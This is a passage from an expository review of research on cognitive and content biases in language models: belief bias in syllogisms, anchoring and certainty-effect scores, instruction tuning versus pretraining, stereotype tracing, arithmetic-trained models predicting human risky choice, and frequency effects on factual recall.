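- Whales are mammals.
- Therefore whales walk.

The argument is valid, and its conclusion is false only because its first premise is false. Calling the argument invalid because its conclusion is false is a content effect, which works much like the prior odds in the Bayesian account of likely answers.

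Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, compared people with five models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have learned the answers from published experiments. On very simple inferences, content made no detectable difference to accuracy. For example, when told that puddles are bigger than seas, both people and models usually concluded that seas are smaller than puddles.

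Syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises as in the whale example, were harder, and believability strongly affected the answers of both people and models. Both tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. They also tended to reject unbelievable conclusions, but in those cases the logic had more effect on their answers. The smaller PaLM 2 model's and Chinchilla's answers depended mostly on believability, whatever the argument's form. Among problems of the same type, those that people found harder were often harder for the models too.

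The third test was the Wason selection task, a puzzle that most people get wrong. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must pick the cards needed to check the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, whereas nothing behind the 3 could. Many people choose D and 3. The puzzle is much easier when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Most people then correctly choose "beer" and "16".

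Lampinen and colleagues required everyone to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. People as a group did not clearly do better than chance, even with realistic rules. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than people and also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, although this difference was not quite statistically significant for two of the five models.

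However, when people made mistakes, they tended to choose the cards that the rule mentions, whereas the models more often chose a card the rule didn't apply to, like the F. This difference is a little uncertain because it shrank in some cases when the researchers scored the models' answers another way. Still, a similar effect of believability doesn't mean that people and models solve the problem the same way.

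### Validity and plausibility inside a model

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the content effect in models' internal states. They wrote 1,280 syllogisms about familiar categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines, covering all 64 ways of combining two premises of the classical kind. With A for accuracy on each type of argument, they defined

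content effect = ½ [A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible) + A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)]

The result is 0 if plausibility makes no difference and 1 if it determines every answer. The formula compares valid arguments only with valid ones, and invalid only with invalid, so a model that calls every argument invalid scores 0. The table shows accuracy for two of the ten models when they answered immediately and when they first wrote out their reasoning.

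| Type of argument | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate | Qwen2.5-32B, with reasoning | Qwen3-14B, immediate | Qwen3-14B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0% | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

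Without written reasoning, both models rejected nearly 40% of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions, but made almost no mistakes when the conclusion was plausible. Written reasoning removed most of this effect.

To find out how the models represented validity, the researchers took the internal state just before each answer. They averaged the states that led to "valid" and subtracted the average of those that led to "invalid", which gave a direction in the model's internal space. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, by asking the models whether single statements were true or false. In the later layers, adding or subtracting either direction could reverse nearly all of a model's answers to the corresponding question.

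The validity and plausibility directions were similar, with a cosine similarity between about 0.5 and 0.64 in the two models (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The validity direction had little in common with directions for two other yes-or-no judgements, one about harmful requests and one about categories, so its similarity to the plausibility direction did not come merely from both judgements having two possible answers. Adding the plausibility direction while a model judged an argument could also reverse its verdict on validity. Across models and prompts, the content effect was larger when the validity and plausibility directions were more similar.

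But a shared direction cannot be the whole explanation, because written reasoning greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing how similar the directions were. A model that reasons in writing apparently judges arguments correctly more often, even though it still represents "valid" and "true" in much the same way.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to separate the model's judgements of validity from its judgements of plausibility. They subtracted its average state when judging plausibility from its average state when judging validity, then added 1.5 times the difference to its state during logic questions. At the layer where this worked best, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 82%, and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B. The paper also reports that Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%, but this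 needs checking because 96.70% is the same figure it reports for that model with written reasoning.

As with the neurons that favour the digit 1, these experiments do not show how training produced the effect.

### Syllogisms in stronger models

Poddar and colleagues gave 160 syllogisms to 14 more recent models. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Flash at 99.6%. The researchers also scored every answer by whether the conclusion was believable. The models averaged 81.7% on validity and 56.2% on believability. Poddar and colleagues conclude that models are good at logical form and poor at judging plausibility, the opposite of people.

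The second half of this conclusion doesn't follow, because the researchers never asked the models about plausibility. They asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises, then marked the same answers as if they had asked whether the conclusion was true. Validity and believability agreed in 82 of the 160 syllogisms, so a perfect logician would score 51% on the second measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a low 51.7% because its logic was good. Bertolazzi and colleagues, by contrast, did ask their models to judge single statements.

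The study's measure of belief bias has a related problem. It subtracts accuracy on arguments where logic and belief conflict from accuracy on those where they agree, and 12 of the 14 models had a positive score. But the two groups contain different shares of valid arguments. From the numbers Poddar and colleagues report, a model that called every argument invalid would get 64 of the 82 agreeing cases right and only 20 of the 78 conflicting ones, a bias of 52 points even though it ignores belief. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest bias, 46.9 points, and it recognised only 16% of the valid arguments, so much of its score probably reflects a habit of calling arguments invalid. The result for the best models is more secure, since the accuracy of four of them differed by less than 2 points between the two groups.

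Small reasoning models still show a content effect. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, describe an entry in a competition to judge arguments by form alone. On its own, Qwen3 4B Thinking got 84.2% right and had a content effect of 14.67 points, though the measure differs somewhat from that of Bertolazzi and colleagues. When the model only translated each sentence into logical notation and a theorem-proving program checked validity, accuracy rose to 95.8% and the content effect fell to 2.28. When the model translated the sentences and judged the formulas itself, the content effect was 20.21, larger than when it worked without translation. Writing an argument in symbols did not stop its content from influencing the model, perhaps because the formulas still used recognisable words.

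Small content effects can arise by chance. The competition's measure ignores the direction of a difference, so random errors cannot cancel out. Kartáč and colleagues show that a system with no bias, accuracy a and N questions of each type should still be expected to score about

200 × √[ a(1 − a) / (πN) ]

With 98% accuracy and 48 questions of each type, as in the competition's main test, this comes to about 2.3 points. In a simulation, only four of the entries in that test had a content effect that clearly differed from an unbiased system's. The 14.67 points for the small model alone, measured on about 500 questions, are far too many to explain this way, because the formula gives less than 4 for that many questions.

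The effect also extends beyond syllogisms. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested how models reason about duties and permissions (deontic logic) and about what is certain or possible. If someone must do something, it follows that they may do it, whether the duty is sensible, absurd or described in made-up words. Content influenced the models in both kinds of reasoning, and even the best models often handled basic steps inconsistently. For example, a model might accept that whatever is obligatory is permitted, but not the equivalent claim that whatever is not permitted is not obligatory. The models had particular difficulty with negation. They did not consistently reason better about duties than about knowledge, although psychologists commonly assume that people do.

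### Possible origins of the content effect

Feng and colleagues could compare answers with counts from their models' training text. Lampinen, Bertolazzi, Poddar and their colleagues examined only answers or internal states, so anything they suggest about the role of training text is inference.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may copy faulty arguments that people have written, or may favour believable conclusions because most text is believable and favouring them helps predict it. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture, more specifically, that most valid arguments in text also have true premises. A model would then see too few arguments like the one about whales to learn that an argument's validity is separate from the truth of its claims.

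In the tests by Lampinen and colleagues, instruction-tuned models did not differ consistently from base models, which is indirect evidence that the effect begins in pretraining. The models also made unusual errors on the Wason task, which is slight evidence against simple copying. Bertolazzi and colleagues cite earlier work that tackled the effect by fine-tuning models on syllogisms with invented words, but even if this fine-tuning works, it does not show what causes the effect.

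Changing the training corpus could help distinguish between the explanations. If models copy people's mistakes, removing faulty arguments should weaken the content effect. If the effect arises because valid arguments nearly always have true premises, removing faulty arguments should do little, and adding valid arguments with false premises should help more. Counting arguments in an existing corpus would be much harder than counting statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer", because an argument has no fixed wording and writers often leave out premises they think are obvious, which is another form of reporting bias.

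## Where decision biases come from and whether they match human ones

Researchers can count how often believable content leads a model to the wrong answer on a syllogism, but many decisions have no correct answer. If a marketing manager asks a model what share of a budget to spend on social media, neither 30% nor 60% is wrong. Researchers who study decision biases therefore change something in the question that should not matter and check whether the answer changes.

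### Scoring a bias from two prompts

Anchoring occurs when a recently mentioned number pulls a later estimate toward it. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, test it with two versions of a question. In the control version, the model reads about a manager who has to allocate a resource, then chooses an allocation from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment version adds a question just before the choice, such as "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" A program generates the 87, so it is unrelated to how much the manager should allocate.

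In its most common form, the score for a pair of answers is

score = k · (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ is the control answer, a₂ is the treatment answer, and k is either +1 or −1. A positive score means that the answer moved in the direction in which people's answers move. A fuller version of the formula measures each answer's distance from a reference point instead of from zero.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) uses questions from the same benchmark but asks each one ten times and divides the change in the average answer by the length of the scale. A rise from 10% to 20% then scores 0.1 and a rise from 40% to 80% scores 0.4, while the first formula gives 0.5 for both. Two studies can therefore report quite different amounts of "anchoring" for the same behaviour.

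The control question matters more than the choice of formula. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models without a control question. They classified each answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated, and found bias-consistent answers in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. In their illustration of anchoring, someone reads that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year and then estimates the state's population. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as biased, but a model that doesn't know the population might give the same answer without the anchor. Another illustration offers a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble worth 150 on average. Taking the 100 coins counts as biased, though a cautious person could consistently make that choice.

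Their comparisons between prompts are more informative because the scenarios stay the same. Extra background reduced availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind) by up to 14.9%, but increased overattribution (explaining behaviour by someone's character instead of their circumstances) by up to 8.8%.

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 or earlier on 30 biases, and most of the average scores were positive, meaning that the models' biases ran in the same direction as people's. Framing, the effect of wording the same facts differently, averaged 0.41 and anchoring averaged 0.39, while a program that chose at random scored about zero. Only two biases had strongly negative averages, both because the models chose change where people tend to stick with what they have. The scores don't show where in training these biases arose.

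### Stronger biases after instruction tuning

One candidate is instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example instructions and answers. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with their tuned versions. One of their tests was the certainty effect, a preference for sure gains that leads people to choose inconsistently. The model chooses between two prizes under two sets of odds:

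| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 |
| Treatment | 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,000 for certain |

The treatment multiplies both chances by four, so anyone who weighs prizes by their probability should choose the same option in the control and the treatment. But many people choose A in the control and B in the treatment. A model's bias score is the share of treatment questions on which it picks the option people tend to switch to, minus the share of control questions on which it picks that option. If the shares are 90% and 70%, the score is 0.20.

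The researchers also measured belief bias, the content effect in judgements of validity, by comparing arguments about real things with arguments about invented ones.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, base | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
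| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every score in the table is higher after tuning, although the rise in T5's certainty effect is not statistically significant. Results were more mixed for the decoy effect, in which people switch to a product when a clearly worse version appears beside it.

A bias score near zero can mean either that a model is consistent or that its answers don't depend on the question. In the decoy test, the base version of GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever the products were. Similarly, a model whose choices don't depend on the odds cannot show a certainty effect. Among the GPT models from GPT-3 to text-davinci-003, those that judged arguments more accurately also had more belief bias, as one would expect if content can bias a model's answers only once the model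 can interpret the question.

Mistral is the best evidence that a base model can have a bias without showing it. Itzhak and colleagues gave the base version a few examples of the question format, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one. Its certainty effect score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned model's score without examples. The examples contained no gambles, so they could hardly have taught it the bias. But the other base models' scores stayed low even with examples, so an unfamiliar format does not explain the whole difference between base and tuned models.

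### Swapping the instruction data

To separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, cross-tuned two models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, finetuning each on both models' instruction data. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists largely of conversations, while T5's dataset, Flan, covers more than a thousand language tasks. Each combination of model and dataset was run with three random seeds, producing 12 models. The seeds change the order of the examples and the starting values of the newly trained parameters.

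They then measured 32 biases in each model, most of them with the questions from Malberg and colleagues, and treated the 32 scores as a point in space. If the biases come from instruction data, models tuned on the same data should lie close together. If they come from pretraining, models with the same base should. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits. For each model, it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

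where a is the average distance to the other models in its own group and b is the average distance to the models in the other group. Averaged over all models, a score near 1 means tight, separate groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
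| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Models with different bases were about 12% further apart than models with the same base. The difference was 4% when models were grouped by instruction data and 1% when they were grouped by random labels. The base model therefore matters more, but a silhouette of 0.104 is low, and the two groups overlap a good deal. With separate scores for each scenario, the silhouettes were 0.066 for the base model and 0.034 for the instruction data. Both were statistically significant, so the instruction data also had a detectable effect.

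The certainty effect and belief bias on valid arguments give a more direct test, because tuning had moved the two original models in opposite directions. OLMo's scores had fallen to −0.13 for the certainty effect and −0.32 for belief bias, while T5's had risen to 0.17 and 0.50. After the instruction data were swapped, most of the OLMo-based models still had negative scores and most of the T5-based ones had positive scores. If the instruction data had determined the direction, the signs should have reversed.

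The tuning in this experiment was lighter than the original, which may have exaggerated the influence of pretraining by leaving more of the base model's behaviour in place. Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest fixed, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The average scores of their retuned models correlated with those of the originals at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. However, the researchers found the same grouping among versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had tuned in full.

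"Pretraining" also covers more than the corpus. T5 and OLMo differ in size, architecture and tokenizer, and T5 learned by filling gaps in text, whereas OLMo learned by predicting the next token. Any of these differences could explain why their biases differ. Llama 2 and Mistral are much more alike in design, so architecture is a less likely explanation for that pair, but their developers have not published the corpora. A direct test would pretrain the same model on different corpora and then tune every version identically. Itzhak and colleagues considered this but judged it too expensive.

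The two studies from this group are compatible. Tuning usually makes biases stronger, or at least easier to measure, while the base model has more influence on which biases appear and which direction they take.

### Stereotypes across training

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has since compared models pretrained on different corpora, though for social stereotypes instead of decision biases. A stereotype here is an association, such as when a model assigns a higher probability to "lazy" than to "diligent" in a sentence about Italians. The bias score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped version a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

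Yahia and colleagues examined more than 780 checkpoints. The score of OLMo 2 1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, rose most sharply in the first 6.82% of pretraining. On CrowS-Pairs, one of the two main benchmarks, it rose from 46% before training to 58% after 20,000 steps, about 1% of pretraining, and then changed little, even in post-training. In three model families, the researchers also swapped internal states between the base and post-trained versions. The swapped states had much the same effect on the stereotyped preference in either version.

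They then compared the scores with each model's training corpus. For every sentence pair, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), counting words within 40 words of each other, to measure how much more strongly the corpus associated the group with the stereotyped word than with the alternative. The models favoured a stereotype more often when the corpus association was stronger, after controlling for word frequency and sentence length. This partial correlation was absent before training and consistently positive from step 2,000 onwards in both OLMo 2 1B and a Pythia model.

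Yahia and colleagues suggest that models absorb stereotypes along with the word statistics they need for fluent language. The correlation across sentence pairs supports this. Their observation that bias and language ability rise together is much weaker evidence, because almost anything a model learns early in training rises with its fluency.

The comparison of corpora used 25 models with 1 billion parameters each, which another team had trained with the same settings on different data recipes. All the recipes produced broadly similar bias profiles, and the differences had no simple pattern:

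- Leaving Reddit out of one corpus moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks. The race score rose on one and fell on the other.
- Keeping only the top tenth of documents, as ranked by a quality filter, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another.
- Mixing two corpora in different proportions gave scores between 61.0% and 63.5% on the other benchmark, StereoSet. The highest came from a 75–25 mixture, not from either corpus alone.

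Some of these differences may be due to chance. Ten smaller Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds had overall scores with a standard deviation of about one point. Their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance spanned 19.44 points, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the range amounts to 14 pairs. The comparison of recipes used one seed for each, so its results for small categories are hard to interpret.

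The similar profiles also don't show that the corpus is unimportant, because the recipes all consisted largely of web text and probably contained many of the same associations. When Biderman and colleagues changed the pronouns in Pythia's training text, a measure of gender bias fell. Editing the text to target an association can evidently weaken it, whereas changing the sources of the text has less predictable effects.

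Training text explains stereotypes unusually easily, because a stereotype is itself a pattern of words occurring together, such as "Italian" and "lazy". Anchoring has no comparable pattern to count, since a corpus cannot associate a randomly generated 87% with a particular advertising budget. If training text causes anchoring, the model must be learning a more general habit from it.

### Biases in newer models

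A common assumption is that models pick up this habit from people. In *CogBias*, for example, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that human biases pervade the text models train on, and suggest that models may learn these reasoning shortcuts along with the language. If so, the models' biases should at least run in the same direction as people's.

Kraishan checked this in seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The test covered six biases, with five questions on each. Only anchoring had a positive average. For three of the biases, averages from the earlier study are available for comparison:

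| Bias | Malberg and colleagues, 20 models | Kraishan, 7 models | 95% interval for Kraishan's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.39 | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
| Framing | 0.41 | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | 0.33 | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |

Confirmation bias averaged −0.139, and escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing plan, averaged −0.070. Availability was close to zero. With five questions per bias, and after correction for testing six biases, only anchoring and framing were statistically reliable. But anchoring was positive in all seven models, and framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation were negative in all seven.

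Kraishan suggests that post-training may have pushed the models past neutrality. For instance, a model that has learned to maximise average winnings would take gambles that loss-averse people refuse. The newer models, small set of questions and repeated sampling could also explain why the results differ from those of Malberg and colleagues.

A sign error could explain the uniform reversal more simply, because the two published formulas subtract in opposite orders. Malberg and colleagues multiply k by the control answer minus the treatment answer, whereas Kraishan multiplies the benchmark's k by the treatment answer minus the control answer. If k kept its original value, the same behaviour would score positive in one study and negative in the other. Anchoring could be an exception if the benchmark scores it by distance from the anchor, as the fuller formula allows. Kraishan reports applying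 the benchmark's settings so that positive always means the human direction, and the published code should show whether the signs are right. Until someone checks, the reversal is weak evidence that newer models differ from people, because a sign error would also affect all seven models alike.

### Longer thinking

Kraishan's main result is about the size of the shifts, so a sign error would not affect it. Psychologists often attribute biases such as anchoring to fast, intuitive judgement, which slower reasoning can correct. If written reasoning corrects a language model's biases in the same way, a model that reasons for longer should be less biased.

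Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning, and recorded how many tokens each model actually used. The limits turned out to be a poor guide:

| Model | Limit of 0 | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,436 |

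GPT-5.1 used almost the same amount of reasoning at every limit above zero, and reasoning could not be switched off in the last two models. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the tokens used, not the tokens requested. The average shift did not reliably shrink in any model as reasoning grew longer. It was 0.031 larger in reasoning models than in the matched versions without reasoning, but the 95% interval ran from −0.010 to 0.074, so there may be no difference.

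For most of the models, reasoning length varied little, and none averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any question, so the effect of much longer reasoning is still unclear. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) did find reasoning models less prone to anchoring in simulated price negotiations (*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*). They suggest that the long chain of thought reduces this bias.

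Written reasoning greatly reduced content effects in the syllogism experiments of Bertolazzi and colleagues. The difference may lie in the tasks. A syllogism can be solved through careful steps, but reasoning cannot determine the right share of an unspecified budget, so a model can reason at length about that question and still have no better starting point than the anchor.

Kraishan also tried a direct instruction to repeat every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five questions, but the average drop of 0.015 was less than a tenth of the original effect and not quite statistically significant.

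### A model trained only on sums

Gambling experiments offer a way to test whether human-like choices require human writing at all, because a good choice depends on a calculation. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), for example, one set of coin-flip lotteries pays $6 on tails and costs between $2 and $7 on heads. Every lottery with a loss below $6 makes money on average, but people commonly refuse many bets of this kind. Prospect theory, the standard psychological account, explains this with loss aversion. It gives a gain or loss of x dollars the subjective value

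v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ · |x|^β for losses

where α and β determine how quickly larger amounts lose their impact, and λ is the extra weight on losses. A typical human estimate of λ is 2.25. If α and β are both 1, a lottery with a loss of $3 is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 3 = −0.375, so the person refuses it even though it pays $1.50 on average.

In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained Arithmetic-GPT, a model with 10 million parameters, on a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. Each equation combined amounts with probabilities or with discounts for delay. The training data included no written sentences and no records of human choices.

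The researchers then gave the model the calculations behind real gambling problems and recorded its internal representations of each option and of the difference between them. They used human data only in the last step, when they fitted a regression that predicted people's choices from these representations. The largest dataset, choices13k, contains about 13,000 problems. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each method explained, first on the problems used for fitting and then on problems held back from fitting.

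| Source of the predictions | Problems used for fitting | Held-back problems |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic number frequencies | 70.8% | 57.7% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, evenly spread numbers | 69.3% | 56.4% |
| Realistic frequencies, altered answers | 61.4% | 38.5% |
| Evenly spread numbers, altered answers | 57.5% | 38.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT before training | 21.0% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, internal representations of the worded problems | 66.2% | 54.0% |
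| Network trained directly on people's choices | 82.7% | 62.3% |

Training on arithmetic alone produced representations that predict human choices slightly better than those of a far larger model trained on ordinary text. On the problems used for fitting, prospect theory explained only 51.5% of the variation in choices. This comparison favors Arithmetic-GPT, because its regression had 960 inputs and prospect theory has only a few adjustable parameters. Even with the untrained model's random representations, the regression explained 33.1% on held-back problems, and training added roughly 25 points.

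Realistic number frequencies made little difference. The researchers based the probabilities on English phrases that describe chance, which tend to refer to very high or very low probabilities, and the amounts on debits from British bank accounts, which are mostly small. This improved prediction by 1.5 points, or 1.3 on held-out problems. Across nine combinations of frequencies in a further test, results ranged only from 55.5% to 57.7%.

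The answers in the training equations mattered much more. When the researchers gave half the answers the wrong sign, so that a gain might appear as a loss, prediction on held-out problems worsened by about 18 or 19 points. According to a note to the paper's main results, the researchers also removed the answers from the equations, so it is not entirely clear what this version contained. Either way, the useful representations depended on learning the results of the calculations, not just which numbers were common.

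Number frequencies did affect the shape of the representations. After training on realistic numbers, the model represented probabilities near 0.5 as more alike than those near 0 or 1, and it represented losses more steeply than gains. Models trained on evenly spread numbers showed less of this human-like distortion. The match with people was still imperfect, since the best-fitting λ was 1.4, well below the human estimate of 2.25, and α was 0.42, just under the usual human range of 0.5 to 0.9. These curves also come from compressing 320 dimensions into one, which can discard a lot of information.

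### Copied choices or approximate calculation

The results suggest two ways a model could acquire human-like attitudes to risk. It may copy them from text in which people describe and justify their choices. Or learning to calculate with amounts and probabilities may lead it to represent them unevenly, which would push it towards the same choices as people even if its training text described none of those choices.

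*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) attributes language models' human-like choices to patterns embedded in language, not to a quirk of computation. It tested models on new scenarios, whose answers they were unlikely to have memorised, and then on the same decisions stated purely as mathematics. A difference between the worded and mathematical versions shows that context matters, but it doesn't show that the models learned their response from people's mistakes, because a story about a risky decision can also suggest what is at stake or which outcome counts as normal.

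The copying explanation does not easily account for Llama 3's choices. The model was trained on vast amounts of human writing, but when Zhu and colleagues described gambles in words and asked it to choose, its answers explained only 14.2% of the variation in people's choices. Comparing the gambles' average winnings explained 31.6%. The model's internal representations of the same worded problems predicted people's choices well once the researchers fitted a regression to them, so they contained the relevant information, but Llama 3 did not use it to choose as people do. The tested version had been instruction-tuned, which may have changed its choices.

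Arithmetic-GPT has the opposite limitation, since it makes no choices. Zhu and colleagues showed that a regression on its representations can predict human decisions, but this doesn't show that the model has human biases. The version trained on realistic numbers gave the correct answer a probability of 98% on problems with similar numbers and 94% on problems with evenly spread ones. If approximate calculation explains the model's resemblance to people, the approximation must be in how it represents numbers, since few of its answers were wrong.

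The calculation account also covers only some biases. It might explain why a model refuses a favourable bet, but it does little to explain confirmation bias or sticking with a failing plan. Copying could in principle explain any of these biases, which makes the copying account hard to test. Training text contains both people's biased decisions and textbooks that explain why those decisions are mistaken, so a model could be imitating that text whether it shows a bias or avoids it.

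Anchoring, the only bias that ran in the human direction in all of Kraishan's models, may arise because a number in a question is often informative in ordinary conversation. Someone who asks whether a budget will exceed 87% usually has a reason for mentioning 87. A model that had learned this from text would move its estimate towards the anchor without copying human errors or miscalculating.

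## Why frequency matters more for recalling facts than for reasoning

A model can learn a general habit, such as moving an estimate towards a number in the question, from millions of passages that share no particular words. But it can learn the year Yale's Beinecke Library opened only from text that gives the year, and the fewer such passages a corpus contains, the more likely the model is to get the year wrong.

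The slope of a straight line is its rise divided by its run, so the line through (1, 2) and (3, 8) has a slope of (8 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 3. A model can learn this procedure from a textbook, a worked example with other numbers or a few lines of code, and then apply it to points that appear nowhere in its corpus. If models do learn procedures like this, the frequency of a particular problem in the corpus should matter much less than the frequency of a particular fact.

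### Rare facts

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the scholarly index OpenAlex, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The researchers scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

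quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives a quality of 0.57 on a topic with a million works and 0.18 on a topic with a hundred. With 405 billion parameters, the figures are 0.81 and 0.40. A model ten times larger does about as well on a topic with 1,600 times fewer works. Model size alone explained 42% of the variation in quality, and the number of works explained a further 18%.

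The number of works on a topic is only a proxy for the amount of training text, and it also affects how hard the question is. Ten references on rural school dropout would be nearly a third of the indexed works on that topic, whereas ten on climate change could come from a million works. A second result avoids most of this problem. The typical paper that Llama 3.1 8B referenced correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The small model recalled mainly famous papers, while the large one also recalled less famous ones.

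The strongest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. But across all 24 topics, its scores had almost no correlation with the number of works on each topic, because nearly all the scores were high. Model size can evidently make up for a topic's rarity over a wide range of topics, but not yet for the rarest ones.

### Distributional memorisation

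Models do better on common facts, but that doesn't show whether their probabilities match the proportions in the corpus. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly in the Pythia models, whose training corpus, the Pile, is open to search.

They first took questions and correct answers from a task and cut them into phrases a few words long. A separate program then picked out pairs, one phrase from the question and one from the answer, that were close in meaning. In translation, such a pair might be "the red house" and "la maison rouge". For trivia questions, the whole answer served as the second phrase. Finally, the researchers counted how often both phrases occurred in the same document and calculated

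corpus estimate = count of both phrases together / count of the question phrase

If "capital of Australia" occurs 1,000 times and "Canberra" accompanies it 700 times, the estimate is 0.7. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the model assigned to the same answer phrases. They defined distributional memorisation as the rank correlation between the two sets of values across all the pairs in a task. It is 1 if both sets put the pairs in the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

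| Task | Rank correlation with the corpus | Trend in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Above 0.35 at its highest | Rises |
| MMLU, knowledge questions | Above 0.25 at its highest | Falls |
| MMLU, reasoning questions | Lower for three-word phrases, similar for five-word phrases | Falls |
| Translation | Not significant | More phrase pairs that never occur in the corpus |
| School mathematics | Not significant | Less agreement with the order in the corpus |

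The trivia result fits the idea that recall depends on how often facts appear in the training text, since the larger models were more accurate and also followed the corpus more closely. The results on MMLU's knowledge questions fit it less well. Wang and colleagues suggest that these questions ask about rarer facts, so a model that answers them correctly has to assign the answer a higher probability than its frequency would suggest.

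The mathematics result is much weaker than it looks. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, and OLMo models did little better. When a model can't solve a problem, the probabilities it assigns to the steps of the correct solution may follow neither the corpus nor any sound method. Because the paper treats generalisation as the opposite of memorisation, even random output would count as generalisation.

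Translation is a better comparison, because the larger Pythia models could do it to some extent. Their scores were generally higher for languages with many matched phrase pairs in the Pile, such as French, than for languages with few, such as Hungarian. So more text in a language may help a model learn to translate it, even though the model's word choices do not match the proportions in that text.

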